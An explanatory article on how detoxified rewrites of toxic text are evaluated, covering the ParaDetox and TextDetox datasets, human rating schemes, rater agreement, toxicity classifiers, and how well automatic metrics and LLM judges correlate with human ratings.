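# Measuring how well toxic text has been rewritten: automatic metrics, human ratings and LLM judges

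## What a good detoxified rewrite is, and why one number cannot easily capture it

Text detoxification means rewriting a toxic text so that it is no longer toxic but still says the same thing in fluent language. It is a form of text style transfer, in which a program changes one attribute of a text, such as its formality or politeness, and leaves the content alone. Social networks mostly block toxic posts. PAN's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2024*, the web page of a competition in the field, proposes showing the user a neutral version instead. *RUSSE-2022* (2022), the report on an earlier Russian competition, also mentions cleaning up chatbot output.

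A person might detoxify the sentence "What the f**k is this about?" as "What is this about?" The call for participation *TextDetox CLEF 2024* illustrates the task with almost the same pair. The toxic sentence is the source, the person's version is a reference, and a detoxification system's output is a rewrite.

### Three demands that pull against each other

A rewrite has to be non-toxic, keep the meaning of the source and read fluently. In *A Study on Manual and Automatic Evaluation for Text Style Transfer*, Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022) formally define a rewrite y of a source x as successful if σ(y) = non-toxic, δ(x, y) = 1 and θ(y) = 1, where σ returns the style of a text, δ returns 1 if two texts mean the same thing, and θ returns 1 if a text is well formed. Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024*,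 relax this definition by requiring similarity and fluency only to reach thresholds that suit the task. Most sources are social media posts that already contain typos, so *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024) requires only that the rewrite be as fluent as the original.

Four rewrites of the example show how the demands come apart.

| Rewrite of "What the f**k is this about?" | Non-toxic | Same meaning | Fluent |
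|---|---|---|---|
| Copy: "What the f**k is this about?" | no | yes | yes |
| Deletion: "What the is this about?" | yes | yes | no |
| Change of topic: "What time is it?" | yes | no | yes |
| Good paraphrase: "Can you tell me what this is about?" | yes | yes | yes |

Each of the bad rewrites passes two of the three tests, so averaging the three scores would give all of them 0.67, although nobody would want to publish any of them. A developer also could not tell from the average what to repair.

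Machine translation has long relied on a different single number, the similarity between a system's output and a reference. This works badly for detoxification. The copy contains every word of the reference, "What is this about?", in the right order and adds only two more. The good paraphrase adds four words and changes the order, so a count of shared words puts the toxic copy closer to the reference than the good paraphrase. Evaluators therefore usually score each demand separately, as *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, 2025) describes. The scores for non-toxicity (STA, for "style transfer accuracy"), similarity (SIM) and fluency (FL) each run from 0 to 1. Multiplying the three for each sentence and averaging the results gives the joint score (J).

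Separate scores do not remove the difficulty because, as Logacheva and colleagues point out, the three conditions are often inversely correlated. A system that cuts more of the source removes more toxicity but also more content. In the example, even removing the swear word to give "What is this about?" hides the annoyance of the person asking. Careful human rewriting can also change the tone. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025) reports a check in which a large language model (LLM) compared 600 French sources with a trained linguist's rewrites. The LLM rated only 10.8% of the pairs as having the same content, 61.6% as differing slightly in tone and 24.3% as having lost emotional intensity. Whether lost tone counts as lost meaning depends on how meaning is defined, and a similarity score must either penalize that loss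 or ignore it.

The TextDetox competitions define "toxic" narrowly. They cover explicit toxicity, meaning obscene or rude words in a message that still has some neutral content. PAN excludes sarcasm, passive aggression and direct hatred of a group, on the grounds that the intent of such texts is hard to make non-toxic by rewriting. High scores on these data are therefore evidence about swearing and rudeness, but provide little evidence about veiled hostility.

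### Where the test sentences come from

Toxic sentences with polite twins do not occur naturally, so somebody has to write the twins. The standard procedure comes from Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022), in *ParaDetox*, who built an English collection of that name on a crowdsourcing platform. It has three steps:

1. A worker rewrites the toxic sentence so that it does not sound offensive and its meaning stays the same, or ticks "I can't rewrite the text" and gives a reason.
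2. Other workers see the source and the new version and say whether the two mean the same.
3. Further workers see the new version alone and say whether it contains offence or swear words.

Three to five people answer each checking question, and the builders keep a label only if a statistical model of the workers' reliability gives it more than 90% confidence. Workers earn money for a rewrite only if it passes both checks, and for answering "I can't rewrite" only if a second worker agrees. The builders ban anyone who submits a copy of the source.

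The builders started with 21,000 sentences, 7,000 each from Reddit, Twitter and the Jigsaw collection of online comments. They ended with 20,437 accepted paraphrases of 12,610 sentences, at a total cost of about $810. They set aside 671 of these sentences for testing, each with one reference, and checked them by hand.

Workers made only 1.36 changes per sentence on average. Roughly a quarter of the edits in the Reddit and Twitter material just deleted or replaced a common swear word, compared with about 3% in Jigsaw. Some workers also corrected spelling or replaced neutral words such as "dead" with euphemisms. A reference is therefore one person's solution and reflects that person's habits, which affect the scores of any metric that compares rewrites with references.

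*MultiParaDetox* (2024) adapts the procedure to other languages. For each language, it takes toxic sentences from an existing labelled collection, or searches for toxic keywords if none exists, then translates the three tasks and recruits speakers of that language.

Most of the evidence about metrics comes from three shared tasks, competitions in which the organisers score every team's output on the same test sentences. The laboratory SkoltechNLP and the companies MTS and SberDevices ran the first, RUSSE-2022, which covered Russian. It used 8,622 toxic sentences from Russian social networks, 875 of them for testing. According to SkoltechNLP's *Russian Text Detoxification*, entrants had two weeks to work on the test set. RUSSE-2022 was the first detoxification competition with both parallel training data (toxic sentences paired with rewrites) and manual evaluation.

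TextDetox 2024 extended the task to nine languages: English, Spanish, German, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi, Ukrainian, Russian and Amharic. Each had 400 pairs for development and 600 for testing, and human ratings of 100 test sentences per language decided the final ranking. TextDetox 2025 added Italian, French, Hebrew, Japanese, Tatar and Hinglish (Hindi mixed with English), which made 15 languages with 600 test sentences each. That year the organisers published one ranking from automatic metrics and another from LLM judges (language models that rate the rewrites).

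The references in these sets share a format but were produced in different ways. Crowd workers wrote many of the English and Russian ones, while two hired annotators divided the German sentences between them. In 2025 the organisers told every language team to rephrase wherever possible and delete words only as a last resort, an instruction the original ParaDetox workers were not given. The French team tried LLM drafts, found biases in them and went back to writing by hand. The Hebrew team had an LLM produce the rewrites and then corrected them. Closeness to the Hebrew references may therefore partly measure similarity to LLM writing, which matters when most of the competing systems are LLMs too.

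### Sentences that nobody can detoxify

Some toxic sentences contain little beyond the insult. Logacheva and colleagues give the example "Are you that dumb you can't figure it out?" Removing the insult leaves almost no content, and expressing it in milder words still leaves an insult. No rewrite of such a sentence can be non-toxic and keep the same meaning, so they preferred to leave these cases out of ParaDetox.

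Teams working in other languages also filtered out texts that could not be detoxified. For the 2025 French data, the team used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to judge whether each candidate could be detoxified. This filter removed about half of the Reddit sentences that an automatic toxicity scorer had rated 75 or more out of 100, and 22% of those rated between 50 and 75. For the Japanese data, the annotator went through 3,488 sentences from an anonymous forum to obtain 600 pairs, and discarded most of the others because the whole text was toxic. For the 2024 Hindi data, an annotator marked 1,007 of 2,328 posts as detoxifiable.

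Some of the discarded sentences were not toxic to begin with, though people disagree about which. ParaDetox workers, for example, gave "No toxicity" as the reason for skipping "you people complete lack morals". But in the French data, the filter removes the most toxic sentences at more than twice the rate of the milder ones, so the test sets lean towards text in which the three demands are compatible. A system that scores well on them has shown that it can rewrite a rude question or a complaint containing a swear word. A moderator's queue will contain a larger share of sentences that a system should refuse to rewrite, and the usual scores don't account for refusals.

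### Three simple systems for comparison

Competition organisers also run a few crude systems as low baselines to compare serious entries against. Three of these baselines recur throughout the literature.

The copy baseline, which the organisers call "Duplicate", returns the source unchanged. Its meaning is perfect by construction and its toxicity untouched.

The deletion baseline removes every word on a list of toxic terms, which turns the example into "What the is this about?" It leaves insults made of ordinary words unchanged. How much it removes depends on the list, and the TextDetox lists range from 133 entries for Hindi to 141,000 for Russian, partly because some languages have many more inflected forms of each word.

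The back-translation baseline translates the source into English, detoxifies it with a model trained on ParaDetox, and translates the result back. English sources need only the detoxification step. This method works for languages without training data, but each translation can lose some of the meaning.

These systems also serve as a check on the metrics, because their weaknesses are known in advance. A metric that ranks the copy baseline above competent rewrites is flawed.

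### How to read agreement between a metric and people

Researchers test whether a metric can be trusted by collecting human ratings of many rewrites and checking how closely the metric's scores follow them. This is called meta-evaluation. They usually measure the agreement with a correlation coefficient, which ranges from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means the metric and the people agree perfectly, 0 means their scores are unrelated, and a negative value means the metric tends to give higher scores to rewrites that people rate lower.

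Pearson's coefficient r measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. Spearman's coefficient ρ uses only the order of the scores, replacing each score with its rank. If there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. A metric that scores every rewrite between 0.9 and 1 can therefore have a Spearman coefficient of 1 if it orders them correctly. Protasov and colleagues chose Spearman for this reason, since their metrics differ widely in scale. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025) reports both coefficients and Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs the metric and the people put in the same order.

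Suppose people rank five systems A, B, C, D, E from best to worst. These are orders a metric might produce at three values of ρ:

| Spearman's ρ | Order according to the metric |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | B, A, D, C, E |
| 0.5 | C, B, A, E, D |
| 0.2 | C, D, A, B, E |

Even a metric whose Pearson correlation with human ratings is 0.8 can pick the wrong winner. If metric scores and human ratings both follow a bell curve, a metric with a correlation of 0.2 picks the better of two random rewrites about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This rises to 67% at a correlation of 0.5 and 80% at 0.8. Papers label these correlations differently; Logacheva and colleagues call 0.418 moderate and highlight values above 0.6 as high.

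Human ratings are often a plain yes or no, which limits how strongly a metric can correlate with them. If a share p of the rewrites gets a yes, the Spearman correlation for a metric with finely graded scores cannot exceed √(3p(1 − p)). The maximum is 0.87 when the ratings are evenly split. In the ratings that Dementieva and colleagues gathered in 2025 to train LLM judges, 11,295 of 12,279 fluency labels were positive, so the maximum would be 0.47. A low correlation on such data is therefore weaker evidence against a metric than it looks.

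A metric's agreement with human ratings can also differ a great deal depending on whether researchers measure it by sentence or by system. Sentence-level agreement compares the metric's score for each rewrite with the human rating of that rewrite. System-level agreement compares each system's average metric score with its average human rating. Averaging over hundreds of sentences cancels random errors, so a metric that is inaccurate on single rewrites may still rank systems well. Averaging does not cancel a consistent bias, such as higher scores for systems that change little.

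A leaderboard needs system-level agreement, while a developer who uses the metric to choose among candidate rewrites needs sentence-level agreement. The team SmurfCat chose among candidates this way in TextDetox 2024, using the non-toxicity and similarity scores. System-level agreement is often calculated from only five to twenty systems. With five, a metric that ordered them at random would reach a Spearman correlation of 0.8 or more about once in fifteen tries.

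## Human ratings and the studies that test metrics against them

A correlation with human ratings is only as informative as the ratings. Most research on detoxification metrics relies on two sets of ratings, one from RUSSE-2022 and one from TextDetox 2024. The organisers of the two asked raters different questions about toxicity and collected different numbers of votes, so a metric can agree well with one set and poorly with the other.

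### How TextDetox 2024 collected its ratings

The organisers drew 100 toxic sentences at random from each language's test set. They recruited raters on the crowdsourcing platform Toloka and set up separate projects for toxicity, meaning and fluency. In each project, a rater went through four stages:

1. The rater practises on 20 tasks with known answers and sees an explanation after a mistake.
2. The rater sits an exam of 10 more such tasks. Only people who get at least 65% right in both practice and exam may continue.
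3. The rater answers the real questions, described below.
4. Tasks with known answers appear among the real ones. Raters who fall below 65% on them must retake the exam. The organisers ban anyone who rushes through three pages in a row in under 15 seconds each, or who skips three pages.

For toxicity, raters see the source and the rewrite in random order and say which is more offensive, or that neither is. The rewrite scores 1 if they pick the source, 0.5 if they say "neither" and 0 if they pick the rewrite. For meaning, they see the source first, then the rewrite, and say whether the two mean the same (1 for yes, 0 for no).

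For fluency, annotators see one sentence at a time and rate whether it is intelligible and correct as yes (1), partially (0.5) or no (0). The organisers then give the rewrite a final fluency score of 1 if its rating is at least as high as the source sentence's, and 0 otherwise.

The 20 rated systems are 17 team entries and three baselines (deletion, back-translation and a fine-tuned mT5 model). Eighteen covered all nine languages, and two covered only English and Russian. At 100 pairs per system in each language, that gives 18 × 9 × 100 + 2 × 2 × 100 = 16,600 rated pairs, the total that Protasov and colleagues report. They describe the raters as native speakers, but the organisers let anyone who declared knowledge of a language apply, and for English the platform also required a language exam.

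### What the form of the question changes

Many other style transfer studies use five-point scales. In *Are Large Language Models Actually Good at Text Style Transfer?*, Mukherjee, Ojha and Dušek (2024) asked in-house raters to grade style, meaning and fluency from 1 to 5. The texts came from sentiment transfer, which turns a positive review into a negative one or the reverse.

| | RUSSE-2022 | TextDetox 2024 | Mukherjee and colleagues |
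|---|---|---|---|
| Rated material | 15 systems, 875 sentences each | 20 systems, 100 sentences per language | 50 outputs per system |
| Style | Is the rewrite toxic? | Which text is more toxic? | 1 to 5 |
| Meaning | yes or no | yes or no | 1 to 5 |
| Fluency | three grades, compared with the source | three grades, compared with the source | 1 to 5 |
| Raters | native Russian speakers on Toloka | Toloka users who declared the language | in-house |

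The 15 "systems" of RUSSE-2022 are ten entries, four baselines and the human references.

The toxicity question makes the largest difference. Suppose a system turns "You are a f\*\*\*ing idiot" into "You are an idiot". TextDetox 2024 uses a pairwise question, which asks raters which text is more toxic, so the rewrite gets full marks because the source is more offensive. RUSSE-2022 uses an absolute question, which asks whether the rewrite itself is toxic. The same rewrite fails there because the guidelines count any open aggression or swear word as toxic. Raters can answer a pairwise question more consistently, because they can agree on which text is worse without agreeing on where toxicity begins. But their answers only show that the rewrite is less toxic than the source, and the task requires it to be non-toxic.

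Raters who see the same text twice should answer "neither", which gives an unchanged copy of the source 0.5 for toxicity. The copy also keeps the source's meaning and fluency, so its joint score would be about 0.5. The 2024 organisers did not have copies rated, but 0.5 would have beaten their back-translation baseline, which scored 0.41. In RUSSE-2022, the copy baseline scored 0.11.

Raters in both competitions answer the meaning question with yes or no, so the guidelines have to define what counts as a loss of meaning. Under the guidelines that Logacheva and colleagues wrote for RUSSE-2022, dropping content is a mismatch, as when "I want to eat and sleep" becomes "I want to eat", but replacing an insult with a neutral word, such as "idiot" with "person", is acceptable. Raters must also judge meaning independently of toxicity, so a rewrite that is still toxic can pass on meaning.

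Scoring fluency relative to the source avoids penalizing systems for typos that were already there. However, a rewrite that repairs a clumsy sentence scores the same as one that leaves it clumsy, and a rewrite of an unintelligible source cannot fail on fluency. Every final score in RUSSE-2022 is 0 or 1, so its joint score is simply the share of rewrites that passed all three tests. The half marks in TextDetox 2024 make its joint score harder to interpret.

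A five-grade scale can record more than a two-grade scale, provided that raters use the extra grades. The highest Spearman correlation a finely graded metric can reach is √(1 − Σpₖ³), where pₖ is the share of items with grade k. For two grades, this reduces to the √(3p(1 − p)) given earlier. With five equally common grades, the maximum is 0.98. If 90% of the outputs receive the top grade, it drops to about 0.52, the same as for a yes-or-no question with 90% yes. The ratings collected by Mukherjee and colleagues came close to this. Every system's average grade for meaning was between 4.70 and 4.98, and an average of 4.98 over 50 outputs is equivalent to 49 outputs graded 5 and one graded 4.

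Human ratings are also less precise when fewer sentences are rated. If people would accept 80% of a system's rewrites in the long run, the acceptance rate will usually be between 72% and 88% in a sample of 100 sentences, and between 77% and 83% in a sample of 875. Small differences between systems in one language of TextDetox 2024 could therefore be due to chance.

### From votes to labels

In RUSSE-2022, 10 to 12 people rated each item, and Logacheva and colleagues combined their votes with a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It alternates between two calculations. From provisional labels, it estimates how often each worker gives each answer when a given label is correct. From these rates, it recalculates the probability that an item's true label is k:

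P(k) ∝ pₖ × ∏ πᵥ(answer | k)

Here pₖ is the share of items with label k, and πᵥ(answer | k) is the probability that worker v gives the observed answer when k is correct. The product runs over every worker who rated the item. The two calculations repeat until the results converge.

Suppose two workers who are right 60% of the time call a rewrite toxic, and one who is right 95% of the time calls it non-toxic. A majority vote would label it toxic. If both labels are equally common, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.018 for toxic and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.152 for non-toxic, so the rewrite has an 89% probability of being non-toxic. Logacheva and colleagues accepted only labels above 90%, so they would have sent this one to an expert, as they did with about 3% of their items.

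TextDetox 2024 also weighted votes by each rater's skill, which it estimated from their answers. Both schemes treat disagreement as error. This is reasonable when a rater is careless, but it also reduces the influence of a careful rater who is more easily offended than the rest.

Logacheva and colleagues found that around 10% of the labels were wrong with three votes per item. With ten votes, the error rate was at most 3% for toxicity and meaning and 6% for fluency. Three independent raters who are each right 80% of the time would also get about 10% of labels wrong by majority vote, and ten such raters would get about 2% wrong. The higher error rate for fluency suggests that many raters misjudge the same sentences, which extra votes cannot correct.

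The published settings for the English part of TextDetox 2024 specify three votes per item. If three raters only just met its 65% requirement, their majority vote would be wrong on 28% of yes-or-no questions. Most raters presumably did better, but these labels are likely to be noisier than the Russian ones from 2022, for which raters had to score above 80% in the exam.

### How far raters agree

Logacheva and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. By Krippendorff's rule of thumb, it should be at least 0.8, though 0.667 is acceptable for tentative conclusions.

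| | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.522 | 0.584 |
| Meaning | 0.448 | 0.458 |
| Fluency | 0.394 | 0.463 |

Two crowd workers disagreed about one time in five on whether a rewrite was toxic, and about as often on whether it kept the meaning, assuming individual votes split in roughly the same proportions as the final labels. Experts did only slightly better. Logacheva and colleagues conclude that the crowd was reliable enough and that the task is subjective.

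Averaging over many raters reduces this noise. If we treat α as the reliability of one vote, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of k votes as kα/(1 + (k − 1)α). The square root of that reliability is roughly the highest correlation that a perfect metric could reach. For fluency, this limit is 0.81 with three votes and 0.93 with ten, so noise alone cannot explain a correlation of 0.2.

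Raters also reject rewrites that other people have approved. Crowd workers checked the RUSSE-2022 references for toxicity and meaning before they entered the dataset. New raters, who saw the references among the system outputs, called 11% of them toxic and said that 18% had changed the meaning. Only 65% passed all three tests. The same raters found 11% of the unchanged source sentences non-toxic, although a classifier had selected those sentences as toxic and other workers had rewritten them. In TextDetox 2024, the references' joint score ranged from 0.72 in German to 0.97 in Hindi. Some of that difference may come from the raters or the source sentences, so scores from different languages are not directly comparable.

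### What style transfer papers report about their raters

The detoxification competitions are well documented by the standards of the field. In *A Review of Human Evaluation for Style Transfer*, Briakou, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) reviewed 97 papers, 69 of which used human ratings. Fifty-three papers dealt with sentiment and only three with offensive language or profanity.

Briakou and colleagues could not tell who the raters were in 45% of the human evaluations, or how many people had rated each item in 42%. Only 20% of the papers reported agreement between raters, four released their ratings and two said what the raters earned. Of the evaluations that used crowd workers, 31% described any quality control. Most papers had about 100 outputs rated per system, with a range of 50 to 1,000.

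The rating scales also varied. Direct ratings on a five-point scale were the most common, and 25 of the 45 papers with direct ratings of meaning used one, but other papers used scales ranging from three to ten points. Papers also used different names for the same quality, such as "naturalness" and "grammaticality", although a sentence can be natural without being grammatical. Briakou and colleagues ask authors to report who the raters were and how well they agreed, to have at least 100 outputs rated, and to publish the ratings.

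*A Call for Standardization and Validation of Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2023) marks the human evaluation in an influential paper by Krishna and colleagues (2020) as inadequately specified. Detoxification researchers took the practice of multiplying the three scores sentence by sentence from the 2020 paper.

Researchers can't check a new metric against an old evaluation unless the human ratings were published. This is why research on detoxification metrics depends heavily on the two competitions, which released their ratings.

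### Skewed labels

When most systems are good, most labels are positive. Only 8% of the fluency labels that Dementieva and colleagues gathered to train LLM judges are negative, or about 109 per language if they are evenly spread over the nine languages. A program that called every rewrite fluent would be right 92% of the time without being able to identify a disfluent one, and their first fine-tuned fluency judges behaved this way. The labels for meaning and toxicity also skew positive, though less strongly.

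The scoring rule contributes to this skew, because modern language models rarely write less fluently than a careless social media post.

The Russian ratings of 2022 are better balanced, partly because the organisers included some very weak systems. Averaged over the 15 systems, 66% of the rewrites passed for toxicity, 74% for meaning and 83% for fluency. At these pass rates, the highest possible Spearman correlations are 0.82, 0.76 and 0.66. A metric will therefore tend to show a lower correlation for fluency than for toxicity even if it measures both equally well, so comparisons between qualities need to allow for these limits.

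### Do raters prefer rewrites that stay close to the source?

Protasov and colleagues suspect that raters may penalize paraphrases that say the same thing in different words. In five of their nine languages, the embedding-based similarity score that best matched the meaning ratings compared the rewrite only with the source, not with the reference. A simpler explanation for this result is that raters saw the source and the rewrite but never the reference, so a score based on the same two texts has a natural advantage.

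In the Russian ratings, raters judged that 87% of the rewrites from two fine-tuned models, ruT5-clean and ruT5-large, kept the source's meaning, but only 82% of the human references did. The references were also less similar to their sources by the automatic similarity score (0.72, against 0.82 and 0.86 for the models). This is some further evidence that raters prefer rewrites that stay close to the source, but the people who wrote the references may also have changed the content more.

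Closeness to the source was clearly not enough to satisfy raters. The deletion baseline had an automatic similarity of 0.89, higher than either model, but raters accepted the meaning of only 71% of its rewrites. Settling the question would require ratings of paraphrases that experts agree are equivalent and that differ only in how many words they share with the source.

### Two studies that test many metrics

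Protasov and colleagues ran the largest meta-evaluation of detoxification metrics and published it at the language resources conference LREC in May 2026. They used the 16,600 pairs from TextDetox 2024 for their main analysis and the RUSSE-2022 ratings as an additional test. For each language, they pooled the outputs of all systems and calculated Spearman's correlation between each metric and the ratings, separately for toxicity, meaning, fluency and the joint score.

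For the LLM judges, they split the 20 systems into 14 for training and 6 for testing, so that a fine-tuned judge would be tested on rewrites from systems that weren't in its training data. But all 20 systems rewrote the same 100 sentences per language, so the training data included every source sentence in the test set, along with other rewrites of it and their ratings. The test therefore doesn't measure how well the judge would handle new toxic sentences.

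Pooling the outputs of different systems also lets a metric reach a fairly high correlation with human ratings by scoring generally worse systems lower, even if it can't separate a system's good rewrites from its bad ones. Logacheva and colleagues also calculated the correlation within each system, and it varied widely between systems.

The sample for each language is also smaller than the total suggests, with at most 600 rewrites from six test systems. For 600 independent items, a correlation near zero has a margin of error of about ±0.08. The margin must be wider here because the rewrites share 100 sources, so differences of a few hundredths between metrics in a single language mean little.

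The choice of ratings can reverse a conclusion. For Russian toxicity, Protasov and colleagues found that nearly all the LLM judges beat their classifier-based score on the 2024 ratings, but that score beat both LLMs they tried on the 2022 ratings. The two collections differ in the question asked, the raters and the systems, so we cannot tell which difference caused the reversal.

*Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, from a student workshop at the computational linguistics conference NAACL in April 2025, covers fewer languages but more metrics. Its detoxification part covers English and Hindi. The rewrites come from GPT-3.5, Llama 2 (the 7B chat version), Mistral 7B Instruct and fine-tuned versions of BART, an older and smaller model. Mukherjee and colleagues tested dozens of metrics, comparing the rewrites with the source and, where one existed, with a reference. They also prompted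 GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 8B to act as judges.

They also combined the best metrics into hybrid scores, but chose the metrics and their weights using the same human ratings on which they tested the result, so they call these hybrids "oracle" metrics. The hybrids' correlations with human ratings indicate what a combination might achieve with ideal weights. A developer who has no ratings to tune on should expect lower correlations.

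The origin of the detoxification ratings is a more serious problem. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* attributes its human annotations for both tasks to the 2024 study by Mukherjee and colleagues. According to that study, however, people rated only the sentiment outputs, and GPT-4 alone rated the detoxified ones. Until the source of the human detoxification ratings is documented, the English and Hindi results deserve less weight than those based on the competition data.

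## Measuring whether the toxicity is gone

Human ratings are too slow and expensive for most evaluations. TextDetox 2025 received 26 submissions in its test phase, and a full submission contained 9,000 rewrites. Organisers and developers therefore use a toxicity classifier, a program that estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, and turn its estimates into the non-toxicity score (STA).

### From labelled texts to a score

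The builders of a classifier usually start with a language model that has already learned from large amounts of ordinary text. RoBERTa is a common choice for English, and XLM-RoBERTa (XLM-R) covers about 100 languages. They add a final layer that produces two numbers for each text, z₀ for "non-toxic" and z₁ for "toxic", and convert these into a probability:

P(non-toxic) = e^z₀ / (e^z₀ + e^z₁)

If z₀ is 2 and z₁ is −1, for example, the probability is 0.95. The builders then run the model on thousands of texts with known labels and adjust its weights to reduce −log P(correct label). This penalty is close to zero when the model gives the correct label a high probability and grows quickly as that probability approaches zero.

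A system's score can be either the share of its rewrites that the classifier labels non-toxic or the average of these probabilities. Suppose four rewrites have probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.55 and 0.45. With a cut-off of 0.5, three of the four pass and the score is 0.75. With a cut-off of 0.6, the score drops to 0.5. The average is 0.71.

Cut-offs vary in practice. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of how language models label online comments, lists 0.5 as the usual toxicity threshold for a popular English RoBERTa classifier and 0.6 for Detoxify, another open-source classifier. Averaging the classifier's probabilities, as TextDetox 2024 did, avoids the choice of a cut-off but treats the classifier's confidence as a degree of toxicity. A probability of 0.6 indicates an uncertain classification rather than mildly rude text.

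### The classifiers in use

The English RoBERTa classifier comes from 2021 work by David Dale and colleagues. Its training data combine the English parts of three toxicity datasets from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. The project page *Text Detoxification with Parallel Data* lists this model as the current choice for scoring English rewrites and a separate BERT-based model for Russian ones.

TextDetox 2024 needed one classifier for nine languages, so the organisers trained the large version of XLM-R on 2,500 toxic and 2,500 non-toxic texts per language, according to slides by Dementieva (2024). For 2025 they updated the data and added six languages. In *nikita.sushko at TextDetox CLEF 2025*, Voronin, Moskovsky and Sushko (2025) list 5,000 texts for most languages, 4,360 for Hinglish and 2,010 for Hebrew.

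The documentation for the two models, TextDetox's *Multilingual Toxicity Classifier for 9 languages* (2024) and *Multilingual Toxicity Classifier for 15 Languages* (2025), reports their accuracy as F1 scores. F1 combines precision P, the share of texts labelled toxic that are toxic, with recall R, the share of toxic texts the classifier finds: F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

| Language | 2024 model | 2025 model |
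|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Ukrainian | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Russian | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| French | – | 0.92 |
| English | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Chinese | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Hebrew | – | 0.88 |
| Japanese | – | 0.88 |
| German | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Spanish | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Arabic | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Hinglish | – | 0.61 |
| Italian | – | 0.59 |
| Tatar | – | 0.57 |
| Amharic | 0.78 | 0.56 |

The score fell in six of the nine original languages, although the test texts may have changed along with the training data. Random guessing on a test set with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic texts would give about 0.5, so the 2025 model is only slightly better than chance in Amharic, Tatar and Italian.

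An inaccurate classifier makes good and bad systems look more alike than they are. Suppose it correctly labels a fraction a of toxic texts and the same fraction of non-toxic texts. If a fraction p of a system's rewrites is non-toxic, the classifier will label a fraction pa + (1 − p)(1 − a) of them non-toxic. The measured gap between any two systems is therefore the true gap multiplied by 2a − 1. If two systems' rewrites are non-toxic 90% and 50% of the time, and we treat F1 as a rough measure of accuracy, the 40-point gap would appear as 38 points in Hindi but only 5 in Amharic.

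### The relative score of 2025

Protasov and colleagues object to the plain probability on three grounds. It inherits the biases of one classifier, it takes no account of how toxic the source was, and it ignores the reference. They propose comparing the classifier's probabilities for all three texts, and TextDetox 2025 adopted the idea. The relative score has two rules:

1. If the rewrite is more toxic than the source, it scores 0.
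2. If the rewrite is at least as non-toxic as the reference, it scores 1.

Suppose the classifier gives the source a probability of 0.03 of being non-toxic and the reference 0.90.

| Rewrite's probability of being non-toxic | Plain score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | between 0 and 1 |
| 0.93 | 0.93 | 1 |

Under the second rule, the standard depends on who wrote the reference. If the reference had only a 0.40 probability of being non-toxic, a rewrite with 0.45 would get full marks even though, by the classifier's estimate, it is more likely to be toxic than not.

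Neither Protasov and colleagues nor Dementieva and colleagues give a formula for rewrites that fall between the two rules. The 2025 results suggest that the score for these rewrites depends on the source. In six languages, including English and Russian, an unchanged copy of the source scores between 0.52 and 0.54 on average, far higher than the probability of being non-toxic that an accurate classifier would give a toxic sentence. One formula that would give a copy 0.5 is P(rewrite) / (P(rewrite) + P(source)), where P is the probability of being non-toxic. The middle rewrite in the table would then score 0.95 instead of 0.60. Anyone who wants comparable scores should therefore run the organisers' published script rather than rebuild the metric from the description.

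The two rules can also contradict each other. If the classifier rates a reference as more toxic than its source, a rewrite can be rated more toxic than the source and still match the reference. The second rule presumably overrides the first in such cases, because human references score exactly 1.0 in all 15 languages. With a classifier as weak as the Amharic one, some references must have been rated more toxic than their sources, and a single zero among 600 sentences would have lowered the average to 0.998.

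The rule gives the references this perfect score whether or not they are toxic. When Dementieva and colleagues had an LLM check the 600 French references, it rated 96% as not offensive, 3.7% as mildly offensive and 0.3% as moderately offensive. The human raters in RUSSE-2022 also rated some of the references as toxic. The rule also helps to explain why no team beat the references in the 2025 automatic ranking, although some had in 2024, because a system could at best match their toxicity score.

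The 2025 overview calls this component TOX and describes lower values as better, but in its joint formula and results, higher values are better.

### Agreement with human ratings

In tests by Protasov and colleagues, the relative score correlated more strongly with human toxicity ratings than the plain probability did in every language except English, where the plain probability was slightly ahead. Both scores came from the 2024 classifier, so the improvement is due to the rules, not a better model. But Chinese was the only language in which the relative score beat all the LLM judges.

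Part of the improvement probably comes from how the question to raters was worded. The TextDetox 2024 raters said which of two texts was more toxic, and the relative score also makes comparisons. Many of the ratings are exactly 1, as are many of the relative scores. But the relative score also did better on the Russian ratings of 2022, for which raters judged whether the rewrite itself was toxic, so the similarity between the metric and the question is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

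An earlier version of the study compared the two XLM-R classifiers directly, using Pearson's coefficient. The plain probability from the 15-language model correlated better with human ratings than the nine-language model's did in all nine languages, including the six in which the 15-language model has a lower F1 score. These F1 scores measure how well a classifier sorts social media comments, most of which are clearly toxic or clearly harmless. Rewrites are harder to sort because many are toxic sentences with one or two words changed. A developer choosing between classifiers should therefore test them on rated rewrites.

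*Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* found only modest agreement for classifiers in its English and Hindi detoxification data. These are its Pearson correlations with the ratings of style:

| Measure | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's label | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Classifier's probability | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.41 | 0.53 |

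The two divergences measure how far the rewrite has moved from the source, without using a toxicity classifier. If the source's features have distribution p and the rewrite's have distribution q, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is Σ p log(p/q). It is zero when the distributions are identical and increases as they become more different. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetrical version that compares each distribution with the average of the two.

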